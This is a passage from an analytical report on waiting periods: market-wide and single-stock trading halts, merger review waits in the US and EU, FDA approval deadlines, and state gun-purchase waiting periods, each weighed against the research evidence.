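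The early close did more harm. One firm lost over $1 million because it could not close out an options position, and traders warned that losses could have been severe if the early close had come on a day when many options expired. Shares in Hong Kong fell 14 percent the next day, and some traders blamed the early close. The staff found the evidence mixed because foreign markets had also fallen after earlier American declines that involved no halt.

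SEC officials told Congress in January 1998 that "markets operate best when they are open" and accepted a short pause only for rare cases of overload. In April the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, set at falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent. They dropped the 10 percent halt after 2:30 p.m. so that it could not prevent a normal close, and went back to halts of one hour and two hours for falls early in the day. The SEC staff explained the higher thresholds, but not why the halts should be twice as long as in 1997.

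### Why 15 minutes

The 1998 rules failed to stop the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. By 2:45 p.m. the Dow had fallen about 9 percent, just short of the threshold for a first halt, and it was too late in the day for one anyway. Prices recovered within minutes.

The advisory committee thought the existing halts were too long for electronic markets and might add to uncertainty. It suggested an initial halt as short as 10 minutes, which could begin as late as 3:30 p.m. The exchanges chose 15 minutes and 3:25 p.m. One of them, EDGA, argued in a Federal Register notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2011), that shorter halts were appropriate because of lower thresholds and because information now travelled in microseconds. EDGA said that 15 minutes struck "the appropriate balance" between allowing time to assess the market and limiting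 time without trading, but it did not estimate how long an assessment takes.

The exchanges did calculate the cut-off time. Orders for the closing auction are due by 3:45 p.m., so a 15-minute halt starting at 3:25 leaves five minutes to reopen. The committee's suggestion would have left the same five minutes, so the choice was between a longer halt and five more minutes of protection each afternoon.

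The table shows the main changes. For the first three rows, the percentages are what the point thresholds were worth at the time.

| Approved | First halt | Second halt | Reason given for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 1 hour at 12% | 2 hours at 19% | Partly the time needed to reopen |
| July 1996 | 30 minutes at 4.5% | 1 hour at 7% | Better technology |
| January 1997 | 30 minutes at 5.4% | 1 hour at 8.5% | Length unchanged |
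| April 1998 | 1 hour at 10% | 2 hours at 20% | None |
| May 2012 | 15 minutes at 7% | 15 minutes at 13% | Faster markets, lower thresholds |

The current rules use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, and close the market for the day if the index falls 20 percent. Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day.

### Five seconds in Chicago

A much shorter pause did take effect during the flash crash. A fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500, in 13 minutes on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software detected that the price was falling too fast and stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to FIA, a futures industry association, this mechanism is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level.

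Buyers returned after the pause and the price began to recover. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with letting traders enter, change and cancel orders, and the advisory committee agreed that it had worked. The timing supports this view, because the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51 while the market rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The recovery therefore did not depend on that seller stopping. But nobody can know whether the price would have turned at about the same time without a pause. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

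A five-second halt gives computers time to respond, but not people. The committee worried that if real news caused a fall, many firms would switch off their trading programs until a senior employee had reviewed the situation, as firms in the stock market had done on 6 May. If buyers stayed away, the exchange would impose one five-second halt after another, each at a lower price. The committee recommended considering a second, longer halt for when the first one attracted no buyers.

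The Chicago pause also did not protect individual shares. About 14 percent of securities fell further than the overall market that day, and some traded for as little as one cent.

### Five minutes for a single stock

In June 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The advisory committee soon identified two flaws. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, and trading stayed halted for the full five minutes even if buyers came back at once.

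The SEC approved a replacement, known as limit up-limit down, in 2012. Each stock may trade only within a band around its recent average price, typically 5 percent either way for large companies and 10 percent for most others. If no one trades within the band for 15 seconds, a five-minute pause begins, according to Mondaq's *SEC addresses extraordinary volatility in stock market*. A mistaken order therefore causes no pause if other traders respond within 15 seconds. The longer wait follows only when no one is willing to trade within the band, which may mean that the stock's value has really changed.

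The system performed badly on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening. The exchanges imposed almost 1,300 pauses in fewer than 500 stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange). Many reopened and then paused again. Because so many shares were paused at different times, traders also struggled to value the funds that held them. A later rule change, Amendment 12, made the reopening process more uniform, and a commentator in Markets Media expected it to reduce repeat pauses.

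### March 2020

The 15-minute halt for the whole market was first used at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it stopped trading four times in eight trading days. The times and prices below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by representatives of the exchanges with advice from large trading firms.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at its lowest | S&P 500 at the close |
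|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt. The exchanges meant the halts to slow a fall, not to hold prices up, so the further falls do not make them a failure. All the stocks in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, so trading in some stopped for up to half an hour.

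The group measured volatility by how much the midpoint between buying and selling prices changed each second. Volatility was unusually high before the halts and subsided soon after them. For shares, it settled at about the level of other turbulent days that spring. In its conclusion, the group instead compares it with the much calmer level of January, but its data support that comparison only for exchange-traded funds. Combined trading in the opening and reopening auctions was close to the normal amount for an opening auction in January, so the halts do not appear to have driven traders away.

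This is a before-and-after comparison, and three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, when volatility normally peaks and then declines. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change after the halts. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose immediately after reopening. Trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped overall. If so, they helped by bringing in buyers, even though trading conditions were worse in the first minutes.

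The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body with a stake in the result, also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Accounts of its findings on trading costs conflict. The federation reported in an abstract that these costs fell, but Investment Executive, citing the published paper, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked in an article by MIT Sloan whether it was necessary to stop the market so often during "a major fundamental shock". If shares really are worth less, a halt only postpones the fall. But Brady was concerned about disorder, not low prices, and the market stayed orderly in March 2020. No one knows whether it would have stayed orderly without the halts.

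The exchanges kept the halt at 15 minutes but changed how futures trade before and during it. Futures had hit their overnight limit of 5 percent before three of the halts, so their prices could not show how much further shares were likely to fall. From October 2020, the Chicago exchange widened that limit to 7 percent and reopened its stock index futures 10 minutes into a halt, giving share traders five minutes of futures prices to consult before they trade. Because of this change, the working group decided not to recommend a new halt length as well.

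### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached both thresholds.

It happened again on 7 January. The market opened at 9:30 and the first halt began 12 minutes later. Trading resumed at 9:57, and the market reached the second threshold in about three minutes, so it traded for only about 15 minutes that day. The authorities suspended the system from 8 January, after it had been in force for four trading days.

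*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility. The length of the first halt cannot be the whole explanation, because the American halts of 2020 also lasted 15 minutes. China's thresholds were much closer together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. In the United States, a further fall of six points brings another 15-minute halt, and the market closes for the day only if it falls another seven. China also had many more individual investors, who may have reacted differently.

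### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

If traders expect a halt, they may hurry to sell before it begins. Their sales push the price down and make the halt more likely, which encourages others to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors know in advance the threshold that triggers a trading halt. As the price approaches the threshold, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and large falls become more likely. An earlier version by Chen and colleagues found that having a halt makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. In the basic model, trading stays closed for the rest of the day, so investors have a strong reason to avoid being caught in a halt. The paper also reports market data that support the model's predictions.

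The second halt of 1997 fits this account. Share prices had fallen by 0.01 percent a minute in the morning and 0.03 percent a minute in the early afternoon. After the first halt, with an early close approaching, they fell by 0.10 percent a minute. Nearly all the firms the SEC interviewed said the second threshold had acted as a magnet. But the fall did not steadily accelerate as prices neared the threshold, and the SEC's staff would not draw a firm conclusion from a single event.

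The magnet effect is less evident before the first halt that day, which was to last only 30 minutes. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the threshold, then recovered about 70 points. Trading volume did not surge just before the halt.

Evidence from China is mixed on whether price limits calm trading. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that were rising towards their individual daily limits while the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the index was within three percentage points of a market-wide halt. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that price limits could calm trading. Traders can often still trade at the limit price, so these results may not apply to a complete halt. *Statistical Properties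 and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviewed earlier research and found no consensus.

China's experience led an advisory subcommittee in the United States to suggest in 2016 that the first threshold return from 7 percent to 10 percent. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group rejected the idea after March 2020, noting that the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching the 13 percent threshold. The group also argued that the 7 percent threshold did not particularly draw prices toward it, since the index kept falling after the halts.

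That last argument is weak, because a magnet effect concerns the speed of selling before a halt, not where prices end up later. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, too soon for traders to react to the threshold. Only the halt on 18 March, which followed two hours of gradual decline, provides a good test.

Studies of trading just before the halts are more informative. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading then. In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020. They report that in most cases, trading volume fell and the market became more stable as the halt approached. A rise in volume would have been inconclusive, since a crash can increase trading with or without a halt, but a fall is harder to reconcile with a rush to sell.

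The magnet effect is probably real in some markets but not an automatic result of having a halt. The cases that most resemble it are the second halts of 1997 and 2016. In both, the threshold was nearby and reaching it ended trading for the day. An investor who fails to sell before a 15-minute halt can sell 15 minutes later, and so has less reason to rush.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a different remedy, which is to base the halt on volatility instead of a price level. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect because traders have no fixed price to race towards.

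### South Korea in 2026

South Korea stops its market for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, has been down more than 8 percent for over a minute. A 10-minute auction follows, so ordinary trading is interrupted for half an hour. A 15 percent fall has the same result, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The one-minute condition prevents a momentary drop from stopping the market.

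The exchange had used this halt at least eight times in 2026 by 29 July, based on the count in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The United States has used market-wide halts on only five days since 1988. Korea halted trading on both 28 and 29 July as investors sold shares in chip makers. The half-hour halts did not end the selling, though they may have kept it orderly. The harm from each halt also matters more when halts are frequent, because investors can't trade on the days when many of them most want to.

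A separate Korean rule, called a sidecar, suspends computerised program trading for only five minutes, while people can continue to trade. It applies to rises as well as falls. On 28 October, the exchange used it when share index futures had been up at least 5 percent for a minute, after strong results from the chip maker SK hynix, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026).

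### Length and trigger level

The evidence about thresholds is much better than that about length. In 1997 the first threshold was so low that a halt of any length would have served little purpose. In China the two thresholds were so close together that they left almost no room for trading after the first halt. No study of these events compared, say, a 10-minute halt with a 20-minute one under similar conditions, and all four American halts in 2020 lasted 15 minutes.

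A halt's length clearly matters when the halt runs into the end of the trading day. A half-hour halt in 1997 did little harm, but a one-hour halt that began at 3:30 p.m. stopped investors from trading until the next morning. The harm therefore jumps when a halt reaches the close instead of rising steadily with each minute, so the cut-off time for halts is better justified than their 15-minute length.

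Among shorter halts, the right length depends on who or what has to respond. Five seconds may be enough for trading programs that are willing to buy but need to update their orders, but people deciding whether to switch those programs back on need longer. Investors may need longer still to meet margin calls. The studies of March 2020 measured prices and trading, so they don't show whether 15 minutes gave investors enough time to find the money.

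Some evidence supports letting the length of a halt vary. After the halts of March 2020, some exchanges postponed the reopening of an exchange-traded fund if the auction price was too far from a reference price, while Nasdaq did not. Funds on the exchanges that could postpone were less likely to need another pause in the next five or 30 minutes. The exchanges list different funds, which may explain part of the difference, but Nasdaq has since adopted the same rule.

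## Merger control: a wait the reviewer can extend

Under US merger law, most large deals wait about 30 days, but a few wait most of a year because the official reviewing them asks for more information. In Lido's system, the affected users extend the wait instead, by objecting.

### Why the wait comes before the deal

Until the 1970s, American companies could merge before resolving any government challenge. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, these mergers harmed consumers while the cases went through the courts. Even if the government won, courts often would not break up the merged company. Congress therefore passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976, which makes companies report large deals and wait before completing them. In 2025 the reporting threshold rose to $126.4 million.

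The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice share the work:

1. The buyer and the seller file forms describing the deal and their businesses. The clock starts when the filing is complete.
2. The companies wait 30 days, or 15 for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers cash directly to shareholders.
3. The agencies can end the wait sooner if the companies ask. This is called early termination.
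4. If an agency wants to know more, it issues a "second request" for documents and data before the wait ends. The companies then cannot close until they have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. In a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, the final wait is 10 days and starts when the buyer complies.
5. If the agency takes no action by then, the companies may complete the deal.

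The wait is therefore a veto window, but an agency needs a court order or the companies' agreement to keep a deal from closing after the wait ends. The FTC's history of the law explains why review should come before closing, but not why the wait is 30 days.

Companies that ignore the wait face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day. They can break the rule even before they close the deal. The oil company EP Energy let its buyer take over important parts of its daily business during the wait, according to a government complaint. The companies involved agreed to pay $5.6 million, about 0.4 percent of the $1.4 billion purchase price.

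### How many deals wait longer

In the year to September 2025, the agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 deals. They opened an initial investigation into 189 of them and issued second requests in 41, or 2.1 percent of the total. Over the previous nine years, that share ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 percent. Large deals are much more likely to receive a second request. Four of the 19 deals above $10 billion received one, compared with four of the 542 below $300 million.

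The law does not limit how long an investigation takes, because the final 30 days start only when the companies have complied with the second request. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's study of publicly known cases, found an average of 9.1 months in the first half of 2026, down from more than 12 months for most of 2025. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*, from another law firm, found a median of 11.6 months for 2025 and 9.1 for 2017. The two fixed waits total only 60 days, so preparing the filing, answering the second request and negotiating take most of the time.

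The companies can also lengthen the wait themselves. If an agency still has doubts as the first 30 days run out, the buyer can withdraw the filing and resubmit it within two business days, in the hope of avoiding a second request. This restarts the 30 days, and the buyer can do it once without paying a new fee. If a second request would add 270 days, refiling must lower the chance of one by more than 11 percentage points to save time on average.

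After a second request, companies often sign a timing agreement, in which they promise to wait longer than the law requires before closing the merger. Under the FTC's 2018 model agreement, companies would wait 60 to 90 days after complying with the request, instead of 30. Companies may accept because an agency that runs out of time might sue as a precaution, and because the agency can offer to demand fewer documents. The Justice Department's 2026 model agreement lets companies answer the most important questions first, but the department can still insist on full compliance, so Akin doubts that the change will save companies much work.

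### The average wait

Suppose 1,000 companies report deals, and the reviewer extends 2 percent of the waits from 30 days to 300. The average wait is

30 + 0.02 × 270 = 35.4 days

To give the reviewer as much time on the same 20 deals, a fixed wait would have to last 300 days for every deal, more than eight times the average wait when the reviewer can extend it. Even if the reviewer extended the wait for one deal in 10, the average would be only 57 days.

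Early termination shortens the average further. In the year to September 2016, the agencies granted it in about 60 percent of reported deals. If those deals had to wait 15 days instead of 30, the average in the example would fall to about 26 days. The agencies suspended early termination in 2021 and brought it back in March 2025. Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* found that they were granting it far less often than before. In the year to September 2025, they granted it in 13 percent of reported deals.

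The extendable wait is worse only if the reviewer fails to notice a harmful deal in the first 30 days. If each day of delay costs $10,000 per deal, the fixed wait costs about $2.6 billion more across all 1,000 deals. If the fixed wait caught one extra harmful deal, that deal would have to do more than $2.6 billion of damage to justify the added cost. The fixed wait might not catch even one, because the agencies investigate a few dozen deals a year in depth and could not examine 1,000 as closely with the same staff.

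A short first wait also gives companies a reason to make a deal look harmless. In January 2025, the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it had altered documents in its filings, withheld others, and sometimes not filed at all. The case was still pending when the FTC published its report.

### The fight over the filing form

The agencies tried to make the first 30 days more useful by collecting more information at the start. From February 2025, companies had to file a longer form with more detail about the deal, their ownership and the markets where they compete. A federal judge in Texas struck the form down a year later. The judge found the FTC had not shown that the benefits would "reasonably outweigh" the "significant and widespread" costs, according to Mondaq's *New HSR Rule Struck Down and Vacated* (2026).

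On 19 March 2026, an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal (Greenfield, Lange and colleagues, *What's Old Is New Again*, 2026). The agencies went back to the old form but still accepted the new one from companies that preferred it. The appeal was pending in mid-2026. The FTC was also considering a new rule, and in August Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) advised companies to watch for one.

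A longer form can add more delay than it saves, because every company that reports a deal has to fill it in. If the form took 10 extra days to prepare, it would have added about 20,000 days of delay across the 2,006 deals reported in the year to September 2025. If each of the 41 second requests added 270 days, they caused about 11,000 days of delay. Companies can prepare some of the form while they are still negotiating, so it might add less delay than this, but most of the delay would still fall on deals that nobody has a reason to stop.

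### Working days in Europe

The European Union also has a short review for every reported deal and a longer one for a few. Its Merger Regulation of 2004 sets time limits for both.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 30 days | 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks to take over the case |
| In-depth review | Until the companies comply, plus 30 days | 90 working days, or up to 125 with extensions |
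| What stops the clock | A second request | Failure to supply required information |
| Who can block the deal | A court, at an agency's request | The European Commission |
| If the reviewer does nothing | The companies may close | The deal counts as approved |

The in-depth review, known as Phase II, runs 15 working days longer if the companies offer remedies late in the process, and up to 20 more if they ask for or agree to the extra time. If every extension is used, the two phases together last 160 working days, a little over seven months.

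Real cases take about twice as long. Dechert puts the average for Phase II cases at about 14.5 months in 2017–2020 and 15.5 months in 2025. Some of the extra time comes from stopped clocks, but much of it passes before the clock starts, while the companies discuss a draft filing with the Commission. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2021* (2021) found that in seven cases pending in 2021, the companies took more than 10 months on average between announcing the deal and filing. Companies also withdraw and refile in Europe, and Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2023* reported that the practice had returned. A strict limit on the official wait may therefore move some of the delay outside the official period.

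### Bargaining power and abandoned deals

A reviewer who can extend a wait can use the threat of an extension to win concessions. If a second request would cost a company $10,000 a day for 270 days, the company would do better to accept any demand that cost less than $2.7 million, even if it was certain to win in court. Akin lists the outcomes of 16 investigations that ended in the first half of 2026. Seven ended in settlements, seven ended with the deal closing without a settlement, and two ended when the deal was abandoned. The agencies did not sue to block any of the deals. The settlements could mean that the agencies found real problems and fixed them, or that companies made concessions to end the wait.

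The case of GTCR, an investment firm that wanted to buy the medical coatings company Surmodics, fits both interpretations. The FTC sued to stop the purchase and lost, but the lawsuit led the companies to sell part of a competing coatings business. The FTC thinks consumers are better off than if it had not sued. A critic could answer that the agency got a concession without proving its case, though the sale may also have helped the companies win.

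The law limits this power. Once companies comply with a second request, the final 30-day waiting period begins. When it ends, the agency must sue or let them close the deal, unless they have signed a timing agreement. If the agency sues, a court judges its evidence. These limits are most useful to companies that are able to wait that long.

A delay can also end a deal that the reviewer would have approved. Merger contracts usually set a date after which either side may walk away, and the buyer's financing may expire too. The harm from waiting can rise sharply on a particular day, as it did when a trading halt ran into the market's close. The trade group ACT argues in *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) that months or years of delay can prevent innovation outright when companies need another firm's data, staff or computing power quickly. ACT has an interest in faster reviews, and it does not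 show how many deals this has happened to.

Counts of abandoned deals cannot settle the question. The agencies reported four abandonments in the year to September 2025, but they try to count only deals that companies dropped because the investigation had raised competition concerns, so their figures leave out deals dropped because of delay alone. Nobody can count the deals that companies never proposed because they expected a long review. But seven deals in Akin's list closed without a settlement, which shows that long investigations often hold up deals the agencies end up accepting.

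Agencies can reduce the harm without changing the law. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) found that major US investigations in the first half of 2026 were more than two months shorter on average than those of 2025, although the statutory waits did not change. Akin attributes this partly to investigations ending before full compliance with a second request. It will take longer to find out whether the agencies missed more harmful deals as a result.

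### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Limiting the reviewer's time may lead to hurried decisions, and the best evidence on this comes from drug approval. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The agency had to finish 90 percent of reviews on time or risk losing money for staff. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. When Congress renewed the programme in 1997, it cut the 12 months to 10. Missing a deadline no longer meant automatic approval, as it had in Kelsey's time.

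Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. They looked for later safety problems, such as a withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA could not reproduce their numbers, and an agency official objected that the FDA approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline.

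Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings but said that the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005:

| Approved | Drugs | Later safety problem, as published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| At other times | 226 | 3% | 5% |

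The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can change the comparison considerably. The two sides also disagreed about how many approvals came near the deadline, since only 28 percent did in the corrected data.

A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), covers 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 to 2008 and leaves little doubt that deadlines change when the FDA decides. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. For other drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month under the first deadline and in the tenth after 1997.

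The effect on safety is harder to establish. Carpenter and colleagues found that the odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. But reviewers may finish easy cases early and spend the full time on difficult ones, so the drugs approved near a deadline may have been riskier to begin with. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also made a comparison with drugs approved after a similar length of review before the deadlines existed, and the drugs approved near a deadline still had more problems.

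FDA staff remained unconvinced. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the follow-up had omitted other likely causes and contained data errors, and that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant" after corrections. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) studied 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* and found no link between the timing of the review and later problems. Only 11 of those drugs left the market for safety reasons, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers concluded that the safety problems might not be detectable from the data available during a review. If so, a longer review would not catch them either, and F(T) in the cost model is almost flat for such problems.

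Another analysis from the same year, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), did find a link between deadlines and safety events. Among the 222 products it covered, approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events. Products reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. Speed alone therefore does not seem dangerous, though the products reviewed quickly may have been the easy cases.

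Merger reviewers who run short of time can extend the wait by issuing a second request, an option drug reviewers lack. Deadlines may therefore lead them to extend too many waits rather than to clear deals carelessly. When the final 30 days end, however, the agency has to sue or let the deal proceed unless the companies agree to wait longer.

Reviewers may hurry even without an official deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that the FDA made 15 percent of its approvals in December, almost twice the share of an average month. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects, although the American estimate is only weakly significant. Drugs whose application dates made them due for a decision in December did not have more adverse effects, which suggests that the rush caused the difference, not the type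 of drug. But the paper could not measure how much patients gained from earlier access, so it does not show that the rushed approvals did more harm than good.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" for drugs approved in a year-end rush. The FDA would check them once more in early January before they could go on sale. This would delay useful drugs by a few weeks, but only those approved when reviewers were most likely to have hurried.

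## Waiting periods for gun buyers and consumers

A cooling-off period gives people time to reconsider their own plans, unlike merger and drug reviews, which give reviewers time to examine someone else's. The best-studied examples are American state laws that make gun buyers wait before they collect the weapon. States have adopted, changed and repealed these laws at different times, so researchers can compare deaths before and after each change. Consumer laws usually let a purchase go ahead at once but allow the buyer to cancel it within a few days or weeks.

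### Lengths set by background checks

Thirteen states and the District of Columbia have a waiting period for handguns. Murphy, Rowen and Wynosky (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a brief for opponents of Maine's law, list the lengths:

| Wait | Where |
|---|---|
| 3 days | Colorado, Florida, Illinois, Maine, Vermont |
| 7 days | Maryland, New Jersey, New Mexico, Rhode Island |
| 10 days | California, District of Columbia, Washington (business days) |
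| 14 days | Hawaii |
| 30 days | Minnesota |

Many of the older waiting periods were based on the time officials needed to check a buyer's record. In 1923 California imposed a one-day wait for handguns, during which the dealer sent the buyer's details to the police or the county clerk. The state raised the wait to three days in 1955, five in 1965 and 15 in 1975, each time to allow more thorough checks. Its legislature first expressly endorsed cooling off as a purpose in 1995. By then, electronic checks had made 15 days unnecessary, and the state cut the wait to 10.

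Congress also tied its wait to record checks. A 1993 law made handgun buyers wait five days in states without an adequate record-check system of their own, until the FBI opened a computerised one in 1998. More than 90 percent of federal checks now finish within minutes. If a check is still unfinished after three business days, the dealer may go ahead with the sale, as *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains, so the government now has that long to block it.

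At least 14 states dropped their waiting periods after instant background checks began. But Maine adopted a 72-hour wait in 2024 purely to reduce suicides and violent crimes. Buyers there have to wait even after passing a check, and nobody investigates them while they wait.

### What happened to gun deaths

In 2017 Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin published an analysis of every change to state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted or dropped a waiting period with changes over the same years in states that did neither. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent, or 22 to 35 fewer suicides a year in an average state, a figure that *Achieving health equity in US suicides* also quotes. The suicide estimate was less reliable because its size and statistical significance depended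 on the details of the model.

The federal law provided a second test because, from 1994 to 1998, it imposed a waiting period on some states while others already had one. Luca and colleagues again found a 17 percent fall in gun homicides. Since these states had not chosen the waiting period themselves, the fall is less likely to reflect rising violence that prompted the change or other measures adopted with it. The two results are not independent, because the 45-year sample includes the same four years.

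Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook studied the same federal law in 2000 and found no clear effect on homicides, but fewer gun suicides among people aged 55 and over. The two studies' results may differ partly because the law changed background checks in more states than it changed waiting periods, so the results can depend on which states count as affected.

Christoph Koenig and David Schindler studied a sudden rise in demand instead of a change in the law, which avoids confusing the effect of a waiting period with that of other laws passed at the same time. Gun sales surged for about six months from late 2012, after Barack Obama's re-election and a school shooting in Connecticut led many people to expect new restrictions. Sales rose less in states that prevented immediate handgun purchases, and homicide rates there were about 2 percent lower relative to other states. The difference was mainly in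 impulsive assaults, with signs of less domestic violence. States with delays may still have reacted differently to the surge for other reasons, such as their politics.

### Why the estimates disagree

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, which estimates the effects of six kinds of gun law together, finds much smaller effects. From the fifth year after a state introduced a waiting period, gun homicides were about 1 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, with a 95 percent range from 13 percent lower to 14 percent higher. Gun suicides were about 2 percent lower, with a range from 9 percent lower to 6 percent higher. These ranges are consistent with a useful effect or with none, but the range for homicides excludes the 17 percent fall.

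Another reason to doubt that cooling tempers alone could reduce gun homicides by 17 percent is that at least one in six would have to involve a gun the killer had just bought from a seller who obeyed the law. A waiting period doesn't stop someone who already owns a gun or steals one. It could have a larger effect if the inconvenience, rather than the passing of an impulse, put some people off buying a gun at all, since there would then be fewer guns in homes for years afterwards.

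Hadah reports that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 12 percent and that repealing them increases gun suicides. The 12 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated 37 percent fall among white people, who account for most gun suicides in the United States. The total should have fallen by well over 12 percent unless deaths in other groups rose. The paper's estimate of 3,000 deaths prevented each year also seems to be based on every state having a waiting period, because it is roughly the average effect applied to the whole American population.

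The effects of waiting periods are hard to separate from those of background checks because legislators often introduced the two together. Ludwig and Cook compared gun suicides among older people in states where both took effect and states where only the checks did. Gun suicides fell about six times as much in the states with both, which suggests that the wait mattered. However, the estimate for states with only the checks was so imprecise that the true difference could be small.

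Comparing states at a single moment would be less reliable than studying changes within each state. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* notes that states with strict laws tend to have fewer guns to begin with. They would probably have fewer gun deaths even without a waiting period. Studying changes within each state avoids this problem, but other things that changed in the same years can still affect the results. Violent crime, for example, fell across the country in the 1990s, but faster in some places than in others.

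Hadah also found no evidence that people turned to other methods of suicide, which would have offset most of the fall in gun suicides. Griffin Edwards and colleagues estimated in 2018 that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2 to 5 percent without significantly increasing other suicides. They found no significant effect on homicides, so the studies' findings differ on which kind of death a wait prevents.

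The RAND Corporation, a research institute, regularly reviews this research. Rosanna Smart, a RAND economist, told Governing that there was moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce both homicides and suicides. "Moderate" is RAND's second-highest rating (*Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows*, 2023). A newer RAND review still links waiting periods to fewer suicides and some reduction in homicides, We Are The Mighty reports. A small fall in gun suicides seems likely, but the homicide estimates vary too widely to support a particular figure.

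### Three days or 14

Nobody appears to have shown convincingly that a longer wait prevents more deaths than a shorter one. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* calls two to seven days the most effective range for reducing gun deaths, but it takes this claim from an earlier source and does not compare waiting periods itself.

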